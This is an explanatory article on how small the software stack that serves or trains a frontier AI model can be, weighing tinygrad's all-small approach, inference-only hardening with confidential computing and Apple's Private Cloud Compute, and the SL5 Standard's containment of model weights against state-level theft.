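# How small the software for serving or training a frontier AI model can be

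## What it means for an AI stack to be small

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and the software that does arithmetic with them, called the stack. The stack has many layers, from the web server that accepts a question down to the code inside the chips. One stack serves the finished model to its users, and another, usually much bigger, trains it. A small stack is one with little code. Size matters mainly for security. To steal the weights through software, an attacker has to exploit a flaw in code that can reach them, and less code usually means fewer places to look for one.

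The weights are worth stealing because producing them accounts for nearly all of the model's cost. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights themselves) and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

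### Weights in use

To run a model, the software turns each token of the input into a list of numbers and sends these lists through many layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by tables of weights. If x is the list going in and W is the table, each number coming out is a weighted sum, y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j. Between these multiplications, steps that need less computation mix information from different tokens and apply nonlinear functions, without which a hundred layers could do no more than one. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. This process is called a forward pass. To write a paragraph, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the forward pass a few hundred times.

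Training starts with the same forward pass, on text whose next token is already known. The software measures the error in the prediction, usually as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A backward pass then calculates, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally, the software moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

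A model with a single weight shows how training works. Suppose the weight is 0.5, the input is 2 and the correct output is 3, and for simplicity the error is the squared difference. The forward pass gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The backward pass gives the slope of the error with respect to the weight, 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.58, the new output is 1.16, and the error falls to about 3.4. A real run does this to all the weights at once, over trillions of tokens. Serving only reads the weights, while training rewrites them at every step and must also keep the intermediate results that the backward pass needs.

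In both cases the weights have to sit unencrypted in the processor's memory. Encryption protects them on a disk or a cable, but the multiplying circuits in a GPU (graphics processing unit, the chip that does most of this arithmetic) work on plain numbers. Cryptographers have schemes for computing on encrypted numbers, but these are too slow for a frontier model. Current hardware can reduce the exposure. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a design in which the host computer's processor encrypts the weights before they cross to the GPU. The GPU decrypts them only inside a region of its own memory that hardware firewalls make inaccessible to the host's operating system. The code that runs inside that region still handles plain weights.

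### The trusted code base

In security engineering, a system's *trusted computing base (TCB)* is the part that everything else depends on. NIST, the American standards institute, defines it in its glossary as the totality of protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware and firmware as well as software. "Trusted" means only that the owner has to rely on these parts, whether or not anyone has shown them to be reliable. The trusted code base is the portion that consists of code: every program whose failure or compromise could expose the weights.

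A user's request passes through these programs from the top down. Request-handling code accepts the connection, checks the user's identity and queues the job. This code doesn't need access to the weights, but it parses input from strangers, which makes it the natural place for an outsider to start an attack. If it shares a process with the programs below, a flaw in it can expose their memory too.

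The next component is the inference engine, the program that loads the weights, runs the forward passes and returns text. It launches GPU kernels to do most of the arithmetic. These are programs that run on the GPU and do one job each, such as a matrix multiplication, and they are unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. GPU kernels read the weights directly.

A compiler has to translate GPU kernels into machine instructions, even when programmers write the kernels by hand. The compiler belongs in the trusted code base even if it never runs on a machine that holds weights, because a subverted compiler can insert a leak into a program whose source code has none. Many AI compilers also run on the machines that hold the weights, generating code while the system is in use.

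The driver sits below the compiler's output. It sets up the GPU's memory and sends the GPU work. On an ordinary server, the driver runs with the full privileges of the operating system and can access any data the GPU holds, unless the hardware blocks it. The lowest layer is firmware, the code that manufacturers put on a chip's small control processors. Customers can rarely read its source and can almost never replace it. Training needs all of these layers except the request handling, plus programs that move data among thousands of chips, schedule the work and store copies of the weights.

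The boundary of the trusted code base depends on the system's design. If request handling runs on a separate machine that can only pass tokens in and out, most of its code no longer has to be trusted, even though all of it still exists. A designer can therefore shrink the trusted code base by deleting code or by isolating it.

### Who is looking for the flaw

How small the stack must be depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attackers into five classes, and the top class matters most here. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints RAND's description of this class as an operation comparable to 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of the public state of the art and spend years on the attack, with a budget of up to $1 billion. They also have infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades, legal cover and the ability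 to intercept communications. An operation in the class below has 100 people, one year and $10 million. The leading states can run more than a hundred of these annually, but they run only a handful of top-class operations. RAND uses Security Level 5 (SL5) to mean a system that could plausibly claim to thwart most of that handful. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet build one.

An attacker like this can use zero-days, flaws that it knows about and the defender does not. RAND gives the example of OpenSSL, a library that many servers use for encrypted connections. Over nine years, its users learned of 21 high-severity flaws. Capable groups have often found such flaws years before anyone reported them, so RAND expects these groups to hold several unreported ones at any given time. However, the experts RAND consulted differed widely on whether attackers have zero-days "at scale".

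AI is also making flaws easier to find. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-lead of the cross-industry SL5 Task Force, pointed to someone who had used OpenAI's o3 model, now several generations old, to find a zero-day vulnerability in the Linux kernel. Thiergart concluded that more complexity creates more attack surface, but left open the question of what a radically simpler training stack would look like.

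RAND's own benchmarks also call for minimizing code. From Security Level 3 up, code that accesses the weights should use as little outside code as possible. At Level 4, the security-critical surface must be small enough for defenders to review and harden all of it, often by hand. "Small" therefore has a working definition based on whether people can check all of the code, rather than on a particular number.

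Trimming the inference engine solves only part of the problem of protecting a model's weights. RAND listed 38 ways to get at weights, including bribery, extortion and armed break-ins, which smaller software does not prevent.

### Billions of lines

Sella Nevo, who also worked on both RAND reports, wrote that leading AI labs can have codebases of "up to billions of lines of code", which makes the software hard to secure. The figure appears in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

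The statement links to *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016), which reports about two billion lines of code in nine million source files at Google in January 2015. That was some 130 times the size of the Linux kernel, which the paper puts at about 15 million lines. But the repository held most of the company's software. Engadget's *Google's codebase is ludicrously huge for good reason* (2015) described it as the code behind every Google service, from Gmail to Slides. The count is also more than a decade old, and it is not evidence about the codebase of a lab that has never run such services.

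Billions of lines is a fair upper bound on the code a lab's parent company may own, but it's a poor estimate of how much code can access the weights. The figure is still relevant to security. Potvin and Levenberg reported that most Google developers could propose changes to almost any file, subject to code review before the changes went live. At a lab that works this way, an intruder who takes over one developer's account can try to alter the inference engine without finding a flaw in it.

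### How to count

Small numbers need as much care as big ones. A line count here means source lines without tests, with a statement of what was counted and when. Four kinds of code need separate entries:

- Own code is what a project's programmers wrote and keep in its repository.
- Linked libraries are other people's code that the program calls.
- Generated code is what a compiler or script produces, before or during a run. The generator gets its own count, because checking the output by hand is rarely practical.
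- Closed binaries are programs that a vendor ships without source, which includes most GPU firmware. They have no line count available to outsiders, and an unknown is not a zero.

Two 700-line programs that run the same language model look equally small on a project page, even if one is written in C and spells out every multiplication while the other is written in Python and imports PyTorch, the library that most AI researchers use.

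PyTorch, however, supplies the arithmetic as ready-made operators. George Hotz, who develops a rival called tinygrad, put their number at more than 2,000, which PyTorch's developers had reduced to a minimum set of 250. At a low estimate of 50 lines per operator, 2,000 operators would add 100,000 lines, making the second program more than 140 times the size of the first. Even the minimum set would add 12,500. These figures leave out the rest of PyTorch, the Python interpreter, and the vendor's closed mathematics libraries underneath. Both programs also need an operating system and, at some point, a compiler, so the C program too depends on code beyond its 700 lines.

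It is easy to make the same mistake with real projects. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat trains and serves a small chatbot for about $100 of rented computing, and Willison gave its size as around 8,000 lines, mostly Python that uses PyTorch. That is an accurate count of the project's own code, but the trusted code base, which also includes PyTorch, is much larger.

A defender wants to know how likely the code is to contain a flaw an attacker could use, and how much work it would take to find out. Even a careful line count is only a proxy for this. One problem is that the count depends on how densely the code is written. A programmer can put five steps on one line or spread them over ten, and a project that advertises its line count has a reason to use fewer lines. The reviewer still has to check the same number of steps, and denser code is harder to read.

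The worse fault of line counts is that some lines do harder things than others. A loop that multiplies two tables of numbers is easy to test against known answers. The handshake of WireGuard, a program for encrypted network connections, is harder to verify, and it takes about 1,200 lines in the Linux kernel. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a joint project by two companies, funded by RAND, just to attempt a machine-checked proof that those lines are memory-safe and follow their specification. According to Galois, doing the proof by hand would be infeasible on the project's schedule. A driver that manages memory for many programs at once is more like the handshake than the loop. Whether lower line counts go with fewer break-ins at all is an empirical question.

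There are three views about what to do with such counts. One is that the whole stack can be small, including training. In *can tinygrad win*, Hotz (geohot, 2025) is aiming for under 25,000 lines to cover everything from a GPT-5-scale training job down to the bus that connects the GPU. Another is that only serving should be hardened. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites where already trained models run on fixed software with minimal features. The third is that containment matters more than code size, so *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for a physical limit on outbound bandwidth that would keep the weights inside even if other defences failed.

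## The view that the whole stack, training included, can be small

George Hotz's company, the tiny corp, had six people at the end of 2025. It maintains tinygrad, a library for building, training and running neural networks. Hotz wants to compete with NVIDIA, whose software is a major reason so few AI developers train on other companies' chips. He is trying to write a stack that a handful of people can understand from top to bottom. A defender trying to keep model weights secret would want the same thing, though secrecy is not Hotz's motive. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026), he thanked the labs that publish their weights.

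### One problem at every scale

Hotz's argument starts from the fact that nearly all of a neural network's work is known in advance, which isn't true of most software. The code a web browser runs depends on the page it loads, but a forward pass does the same multiplications in the same order whatever the text is about. (Mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many blocks of weights, are a partial exception.) A compiler can therefore plan the whole computation before it starts, including which processor does each piece and where each number is stored until it is used.

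AI developers use different software to divide work at each level of the hardware, such as a communication library between machines and a compiler for the registers inside a core. In the July 2025 post, geohot argued that "it's all the same underlying problem at different scales", and that one search could handle all of it. Eight GPUs can add up 8,000 products, for instance, by each adding 1,000 and then combining the eight partial sums. If each GPU has 100 cores, each core can add ten products before the cores combine their results, and the arithmetic units inside a core can split the ten again. At every level the planner has to choose how to divide the sum, and a bad choice wastes time moving partial results around.

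The search can be as crude as having software propose a plan, time it and keep it if it is faster. Hotz expects the best plan to be computationally hard to find, and doesn't much care whether people search with language models, logic solvers or reinforcement learning. He is betting on what the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the bitter lesson, that general methods that use a lot of computation have tended to beat methods built on human expertise. If that holds here, a short description of the hardware and a lot of computing time can replace years of hand tuning.

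In *Five years of tinygrad*, George Hotz blamed compatibility for the size of existing software. In his example, an LLM server only has to accept requests in OpenAI's format and answer them quickly on a GPU. The servers people actually use, together with their dependencies, total "millions and millions of lines" because each piece has to be compatible with the others. Hotz guessed that 98% of all software consists of workarounds like these, but he offered no measurement, and it's hard to see how anyone could make one. His remedy is for tinygrad to have its own versions of the neighbouring layers. It already includes its own GPU drivers, and the company is removing LLVM, the outside compiler it still relied on.

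### How tinygrad works

In tinygrad, as in PyTorch, programmers work with tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. Tinygrad's tensors are lazy, which means that tinygrad records an operation, such as multiplying two tensors, in a graph and computes the result only when the program needs it. This delay lets the compiler plan a long run of operations together.

Tiny corp's *tinygrad* website lists only three types of operation. Elementwise operations treat each entry separately, as in adding two tensors or taking square roots. Reduce operations shrink a tensor, for example by summing each row. Movement operations rearrange a tensor without copying it. Matrix multiplication is missing from the list because tinygrad builds it from these three. Each entry in the product of two N × N tables is

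C_ik = Σ_j A_ij B_jk

Movement operations line up the two tables in a three-dimensional grid so that A_ij and B_jk meet at position (i, k, j). An elementwise multiplication then gives all the products, and a reduce operation sums them over j.

Because tinygrad hasn't computed anything yet, it can fuse the three steps into a single GPU kernel that adds each product to a running total and never stores the grid. Running the steps separately would waste a lot of memory. For N = 1,024, the grid has 1.07 billion entries, or 4.3 GB at four bytes each, while the answer takes only 4 MB.

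The compiler does this kind of work with rewriting rules, each of which finds a pattern in the graph and replaces it. One example, from a guide for AI coding agents on skills.sh (2026), replaces x + x with x × 2. The compiler applies many such rules in stages to simplify the graph, divide it into kernels and turn each kernel into code for a particular chip. It can also run a beam search, which keeps the few fastest versions of a kernel, tries changes to each and times the results. A programmer has to supply only about 25 low-level operations to support a new chip, according to tiny corp's *tinygrad* package page. That is a tenth of PyTorch's minimum set.

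The short list of operations also means that training takes little extra code. Every operation has a simple rule for its gradient. If the forward pass multiplied w by x, the slope of the error with respect to w is x times the slope with respect to the product. If it summed a row, every entry in the row gets the slope of the sum, which a movement operation can copy across the row. Tinygrad applies these rules backwards through the graph to produce a second graph, made of the same operations, which goes through the same compiler. For example, the backward pass for a matrix multiplication is two more matrix multiplications, one for the inputs and one for the weights, and nobody has to write special kernels for them.

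A program that only serves a model uses the first graph. To train one, it also needs the gradient rules, an optimizer (the code that adjusts the weights) and something to load the data. The package page has a complete training loop, in about twenty lines, for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. This is the most convincing part of Hotz's case, because a stack that can serve a model already has most of the arithmetic needed to train one.

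### The line counts

In July 2025 Hotz compared the size of tinygrad's code with that of two other frameworks, PyTorch and Google's JAX, and of MLIR, a toolkit for building compilers. He counted his own code and asked ChatGPT to estimate the size of the others.

| Software | Lines | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| tinygrad, July 2025 | 14,556 | Hotz's count |
| tinygrad, December 2025, without tests | 18,935 | Hotz's count |
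| JAX, July 2025 | 400,000 | ChatGPT's estimate |
| MLIR, July 2025 | 950,000 | ChatGPT's estimate |
| PyTorch, July 2025 | 3,300,000 | ChatGPT's estimate |

By these figures, JAX was 27 times the size of tinygrad in July, and PyTorch was 227 times its size. ChatGPT is a strange source for the numbers, since all three projects are public and a counting program could measure them in minutes. It is also unclear whether the estimates include tests. But the gap would still be very large even if ChatGPT was wrong by a factor of two.

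Dense code explains little of the gap. Tinygrad's style allows lines of 150 characters, while Python's style guide recommends 79. Doubling the December count to correct for this gives about 38,000 lines, still less than a tenth of JAX. The developers also reject "code golf", which means writing a program in as few characters as possible, and ask contributors to reduce complexity instead.

A bigger problem is that the count leaves out much of the code. Tinygrad's current release, 0.14.0, doesn't give a line count, but its installable file is 2.8 MB compressed. Twenty thousand lines of 150 characters would take up 3 MB before compression, and source code usually compresses to a third of its size or less, so the package must contain much more than 20,000 lines of hand-written Python. Much of the rest is probably code that scripts generate from chip vendors' definitions, which the developers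 exclude from their total. Tinygrad also needs an operating system and the Python interpreter, which is several hundred thousand lines of C. Hotz's "0 dependencies (except pure Python)" is a fair description of a Python project, but a trusted code base includes the interpreter and operating system too.

### The AMD contract

The best public test of Hotz's claim is MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that measures how long companies take to train a given model to a given quality. AMD once turned down the tiny corp's request to put its MI300X chip through MLPerf, according to Wccftech's *AMD Shows Reluctance With Instinct MI300X AI Accelerators & Its Performance*. By July 2025 the two companies had a contract that gave the tiny corp a year to get Llama 405B, Meta's open model with 405 billion weights, training as fast on AMD's chips as on NVIDIA's.

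The run did not appear in the June 2026 round, the one closest to the deadline. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) describes AMD's own entry, which covered an image generator and two smaller Llama models. The tiny corp entered separately. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026), where entrants describe their own work, the company describes training the eight-billion-weight Llama 8B on single machines with AMD MI350 chips. Nobody else managed the 405B model on non-NVIDIA hardware either, and *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (Mujtaba) lists only NVIDIA's result for it.

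The smaller run is still an achievement. MLCommons requires every entry to meet an accuracy threshold, so about six people's software, including its driver, trained a useful model on current hardware. But the run did not test the part of Hotz's claim that is most in doubt. AMD led the development of the 8B benchmark, which *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Training v5.1 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2025) describes as a more accessible version of the 405B one.

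The difference is largely memory. A common training recipe needs about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages that the optimizer keeps. An eight-billion-weight model then needs 128 GB, which fits on a single MI350X chip with 288 GB. A 405-billion-weight model needs about 6.5 TB, nearly three times the 2.3 TB in a machine with eight such chips. Even half that requirement would not fit. Unlike the 8B run, the 405B run would therefore have required tinygrad to schedule work across machines, the largest scale of what Hotz claims is a single problem.

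A proper test wouldn't take a giant cluster. The computer maker HPE ran the 405B training benchmark on one rack of NVIDIA chips in 475 minutes, and cut the time to 50 minutes by adjusting the training settings. The cloud company CoreWeave finished it in less than ten minutes, but used 4,096 GPUs.

The tiny corp's statement gave no training time. Mujtaba lists about 109 minutes for the 8B benchmark on eight MI350X chips, 87 on eight of AMD's faster MI355X and 64 on eight of NVIDIA's GB300. AMD's engineers relied heavily on the hand work that Hotz wants to eliminate. Arunachalam and colleagues describe kernels hand-tuned in assembly language, with a file of precomputed settings for every matrix shape used in training. In the image generator, replacing one kind of normalization kernel with a custom version raised speed by 28%. They also trained the 8B model with four-bit numbers, which let a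 chip do roughly twice as much arithmetic as eight-bit ones, while the tiny corp used a mixture of eight and sixteen bits. Tinygrad's search would have to find gains of this size automatically.

By November 2026 Google's Gemini Neon was writing GPU kernels better than Hotz could, and he had come to think that the powerful search he had always imagined for tinygrad "was just an LLM". That supports his view that writing fast kernels is a search problem with a measurable goal, but it helps less with keeping the stack small. A reviewer can read a 20,000-line compiler once and then have some reason to trust every kernel it generates. Nobody can review a language model this way, so each kernel it writes is more code to check. Tests will catch a kernel that multiplies wrongly, but they may well miss one that multiplies correctly and also copies the weights somewhere else.

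The evidence on serving is better. Hotz runs Kimi K3.1, a large open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, in tinygrad on his own machines. He also had a team of Claude models build a tinygrad-based server, and said it performed better than anything he could have written in a reasonable time. According to daily.dev's *tinygrad*, openpilot, the driver-assistance software from Hotz's earlier company comma.ai, uses tinygrad in production.

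### Small because it does less

In July 2025, Hotz himself raised the objection that tinygrad might be small only because it is slower and has fewer features than its rivals, and would be as big as they are by the time it caught up. He replied that its features were already competitive and that search would make it faster without adding code. In December he added that it "outperforms PyTorch on many workloads", without naming any. Some readers on the forum Hacker News were unimpressed. In iyaja's thread *Five Years of Tinygrad*, one commenter asked what the project had achieved in five years, and another quoted the company's own goal of reproducing a common set of papers on one NVIDIA GPU twice as fast as PyTorch.

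Tinygrad's history gives the objection some support. According to tinygrad's *Releases*, version 0.5.0 had 2,223 lines and version 0.8.0 had 4,981, just under the developers' own limit of 5,000. The December 2025 count was almost four times that limit. The code grew by 4,379 lines between Hotz's July and December posts. If it grew by that much again, it would reach about 23,300 lines, which is within the 25,000-line target but well above the roughly 20,000 he expected of the finished product. According to its package page, tinygrad also still lacks full equivalents of two JAX functions, one of which spreads a computation over several devices.

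However, a library that does less is not necessarily worse for a defender. Much of PyTorch's code supports hardware and programs that a lab with one family of models and one type of chip will never use. Such a lab could use a library that did only what the lab needed, provided it was fast enough. If a training run costs $200 million, all of it for computing, a stack that runs at 80% of the usual speed raises the cost to $250 million. A company that takes state-sponsored theft seriously might pay the extra $50 million, though one in a close race with its competitors would probably mind the lost weeks more than the money.

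The contract describes most of the experiment that would settle the matter. Someone would have to train the 405B model with tinygrad on several machines and come close to NVIDIA's time with the same number of chips. The code, including any kernels that language models wrote, would have to stay under 25,000 lines. The objection would be right if the count rose into the hundreds of thousands along the way, or if the times stayed far behind however much computing went into the search.

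Even success on the benchmark would not show that Hotz had met the "GPT-5-scale" part of his goal, because benchmark runs are short. Microsoft's Azure finished the 405B benchmark on 8,192 GPUs in about seven minutes. A frontier training run lasts weeks or months, during which chips fail and the software has to recover. AMD's training software has a separate component for managing the cluster and surviving such failures, and Hotz would have to fit that job into his 25,000 lines too.

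## The view that only serving should be hardened

Hotz wants one small stack for everything. A less ambitious plan is inference-only hardening, which means building a small, closely checked stack for serving and letting training keep its millions of lines. At its strongest, the case for it runs like this:

1. Serving runs a fixed computation on fixed weights.
2. Code for a fixed computation rarely has to change. A lab can therefore freeze it, review all of it and sign the approved version, so that machines refuse to run anything else.
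3. Serving is where outsiders can most easily reach the weights.
4. Training code changes daily and needs many engineers, so a lab could not freeze it or review all of it without stopping its own research.
5. A lab should therefore put its effort into a small serving stack and leave the training stack large.

Someone could accept the first four points and still reject the fifth, because a thief who can't get the weights from the servers may be able to get them from the training cluster.

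### Are the premises true?

Serving runs a fixed computation almost by definition, since it only reads the weights. Once loaded, a serving machine therefore never needs to send the weights anywhere, and a rule forbidding this would not interfere with serving. A training run has to keep saving copies of the weights in case a machine fails, so the same rule would break training.

Whether a lab can leave the code alone is less certain. New models may bring new kinds of layers, and engineers keep finding ways to serve the old ones more cheaply. A lab that freezes its code has to go without those savings for a while. RAND accepts this trade-off in its proposed inference sites. It thinks organisations could build them today with proven technology, but it lists fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access among the constraints on their general use. It recommends the sites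 for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which are very different uses from running a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

The evidence on exposure is better. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* describes deployed models as prime targets because they connect to outside networks. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explicitly defends putting inference first, calling it "both a high-risk and the most tractable phase" for protecting weights with software. It argues that during training, the weights keep changing and stay on a few purpose-built clusters that the lab controls closely. To serve the model, the lab copies finished weights onto rented GPUs in many data centres, where they stay the same through millions of requests. An attacker can therefore copy them in pieces over several weeks, and the pieces will still fit together.

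Jain and colleagues worry about attacks that don't involve breaking into the serving software. In one that they cite, researchers reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording the traffic between a computer's main processor and its GPU. CloakLM scatters the weights around the GPU's memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. It assumes that the drivers, the firmware and the serving software are trustworthy. Such attacks are a good reason to worry about where the hardware is, but they have little bearing on code size, and CloakLM doesn't remove any code from the trusted code base.

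Their point that the weights change during training is also weaker than it looks, because a copy saved in the last week of a long run may be nearly as useful to a thief as the final version.

The claim that training code changes daily and passes through many hands rests more on common sense than on measurement, since changing that code is a large part of what AI researchers do. It is compatible with Jain and colleagues' description of training as tightly controlled, because they are describing the infrastructure. A cluster with no outsiders' machines in it can still run code that a few hundred employees are editing.

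### Confidential inference, step by step

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to build a server along these lines. Pattern Labs is a security company that has since renamed itself Irregular. The design is for a lab that runs its model on another company's machines and doesn't want to trust that company. It assumes an attacker who already controls everything on those machines except an enclave, a hardware-protected region of memory like the one in Red Hat's GPU design. The process goes as follows:

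1. Engineers build the program that will run in the enclave and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The lab encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted copy in ordinary storage. The key stays in a key management system, a service that uses a key only on behalf of callers its rules allow.
3. A loader on the rented machine starts the enclave, which can communicate with the outside only through one predefined channel. The encrypted weights come in through that channel.
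4. The hardware measures the code it has started and signs a document containing the result. This is called attestation. The document also carries a public key that the enclave has just generated.
5. The key management system checks the signature and compares the measurements with the approved ones. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it back.
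6. The enclave decrypts the weights, loads the model and starts answering requests.

The hardware must prove what code is running before anyone releases the key. Someone who steals the stored file gets only encrypted data, and altering the program to get the key fails because it changes the program's hash.

The weights still have to reach the GPU. In one version, which follows Red Hat's pattern, the main processor's enclave encrypts them again for the GPU. In the other, only the GPU can obtain the key, and the software on the main processor passes along data it can't decrypt. The second version is much better for shrinking the trusted code base, because it prevents the host's operating system and most of its programs from reading the weights. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the GPU as a single device and leave the links between GPUs out of scope.

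The lab also has to decide where to keep the key that decrypts the weights, which can matter as much as the quality of the code. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient place, but an intruder who takes over the lab's administrator account can then edit the access rules and decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave. The lab can instead run its own key service, which it has to build securely and connect to over an outside network. Or it can run the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's requirements for Security Levels 4 and 5 as effectively including this last option, and they note that some current enclaves make it difficult because they have no permanent storage.

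Above all, the code inside the enclave must do nothing with the weights that inference doesn't require. Everyone with something to lose must be able to audit the source. They also need assurance that the running program matches that source, ideally through a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file. The engineers should start from an empty system image, add only the libraries they need and audit those.

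These rules favour small code but don't limit its size. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the Linux kernel, Docker (a tool for packaging software) and PyTorch among the components whose flaws would endanger the enclave. An enclave could follow the design and still contain many millions of lines of code.

Their design does support the idea that serving code can stay the same for a long time. The enclave program is a general model loader, and they expect that a good one could run many models without frequent changes. But since the program's contents aren't secret, the model's architecture has to arrive encrypted along with the weights. The auditors therefore approve the program without seeing the exact computation it will perform. That is fine if the architecture file can only combine operations from a fixed list, as tinygrad's graphs do. If the file can contain arbitrary code, the auditors haven't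 reviewed the code that matters most.

Signing doesn't stop an attacker from using an old enclave program after someone finds a flaw in it. The hardware will still truthfully attest that it is the program engineers once approved, so an attacker can start the retired version and request the key. The lab has to remove old versions from the key service's rules, so even a frozen program needs some maintenance.

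### Private Cloud Compute

Apple has run a system of this general kind since 2024. *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple built them to keep users' data private, even from its own staff, rather than to keep weights secret. Most of the engineering also applies to protecting weights, because the data and the weights are both unencrypted in the same machine while it processes a request.

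Apple built the servers without much of what administrators normally rely on. The servers have no remote shell, the usual way to log in to a distant machine and run commands. They have no interactive debugger and no general-purpose logging, so the only logs and measurements that can leave the servers are of types Apple has specified and audited in advance. They also can't generate new machine code while running. Many AI compilers do this, so Apple's servers are useful evidence that a production service can manage without it.

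The remaining software is a cut-down version of the foundations of iOS and macOS, plus machine-learning software written for the purpose. Apple used Swift, a language that rules out many memory errors, for the parts that control and dispatch requests. Initial processing of each request runs in a separate region of memory. The servers run only code that Apple has signed.

Apple also promised to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of entering it in a public log that nobody can alter undetected. It gives researchers tools to run a version of the software on a Mac, and releases source code for some of the security-critical parts. Users' devices enforce part of this promise by sending data only to servers whose attested software appears in the log.

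Inspecting a published image is still much harder than reading source code. According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, neither Apple nor Meta, which runs a similar service for WhatsApp, had fully reproducible builds, so outsiders couldn't confirm that the published source matched the running programs. Auditors rated this a high-severity problem at Meta because changing a single instruction could add a backdoor. The post calls the trusted base of such systems "still pretty large". Apple advertises an "extremely narrow attack surface" but gives no line count, and its software still includes an operating system, a subset of iOS.

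Since June 2026, there has been less reason to think that only a company with its own chips and operating system could do this. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an extension to Google's data centres, where the service runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, which NVIDIA confirmed are Blackwells. It runs larger models that Apple built with Google's Gemini technology. Apple counts everything from the firmware through both layers of operating system to the application as trusted, and it planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. The extension shows that the method can work on the kind of hardware AI labs rent, but it also makes Apple depend on code from three other companies.

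Apple's promise to keep no user data depends on its servers doing only inference. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that training on the data would retain it, which would probably make it impossible to compute without leaving a trace. This supports the argument's starting point, because Apple could make a strong, checkable promise partly by limiting the servers to inference, the easier job.

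### Serving first or serving only

These designs leave training out of scope without implying that it can't be secured. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call protecting weights during and just after training "crucial" and suggest two ways to do it. A lab can either harden its training machines as well as it can and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as it has an encrypted copy for serving, or train inside an enclave. Jain and colleagues leave training defences to future work.

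*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats the focus on inference as a gap. It draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked confidential computing, the use of hardware enclaves like these, fourth in importance among AI security priorities. Microsoft and OpenAI are bringing confidential computing to production inference, as are Amazon and Anthropic. The paper calls for confidential training too, because training pipelines hold equally sensitive material, including saved copies of weights that represent months of computing. The SL5 Standard (Thiergart and colleagues) puts training and serving together inside its Weight Enclaves, which are isolated parts of a network rather than hardware enclaves.

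So people explicitly defend hardening serving first, but a lab that adopts these designs and never gets round to the rest will have hardened only serving.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state attacker has a 30% chance of stealing the weights through serving and an independent 20% chance of stealing them through training. The chance that at least one attempt works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. If hardening only serving cuts the serving risk to 1%, the total falls to 1 − 0.99 × 0.8, or about 21%. That is a big improvement, which supports hardening serving first. But eliminating the remaining serving risk would lower the total by less than one percentage point. An attacker who notices the change will also move people to the training side. If that raises the chance of success there to 35%, the total rises to about 36%, and most of the benefit is lost.

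The view holds up only if a lab can keep the training risk low without making the training code small. This may be possible, because a training cluster has no public users, so a lab can cut it off from the internet and restrict who gets in. The serving stack must also be small while running at a speed customers will accept. Neither Apple nor Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer evidence of such a stack, though they show how to freeze and inspect serving code of any size.

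The claim that finished weights can stay on the serving side may be the hardest to establish. Labs keep training models after the first release, and in reinforcement learning a model generates text during its own training. If only the approved serving program can get the decryption key, the encrypted copy can't be used for further training. The lab must then either keep another copy somewhere less protected or let training software get the key too, and in both cases the weights are only as safe as the training side.

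## The view that containment matters more than code size

A lab can put training and serving behind the same barrier, rather than leave training less protected, and try to stop the weights from getting out even if an attacker controls the software inside. People who favour containment expect the most capable attackers to find a flaw in almost any stack, large or small, so they want a defence that still works after a break-in.

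The fullest statement of this view is the SL5 Standard, which Thiergart and colleagues released in March 2026 as draft version 0.1. The June update, still numbered 0.1, has 43 controls. The standard adds requirements to NIST's general catalogue of security controls and is meant to let labs reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Software is quicker to change, so this focus doesn't show that Thiergart and colleagues think code size is unimportant.

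### Weight Enclaves

Under the standard, a lab does all work on its most sensitive models in a private network with no outside connections. As written, this seems to rule out selling access to those models over the internet. The network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold everything that needs direct access to the weights, including training, inference, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model). Systems that can work without the weights must stay outside the enclaves.

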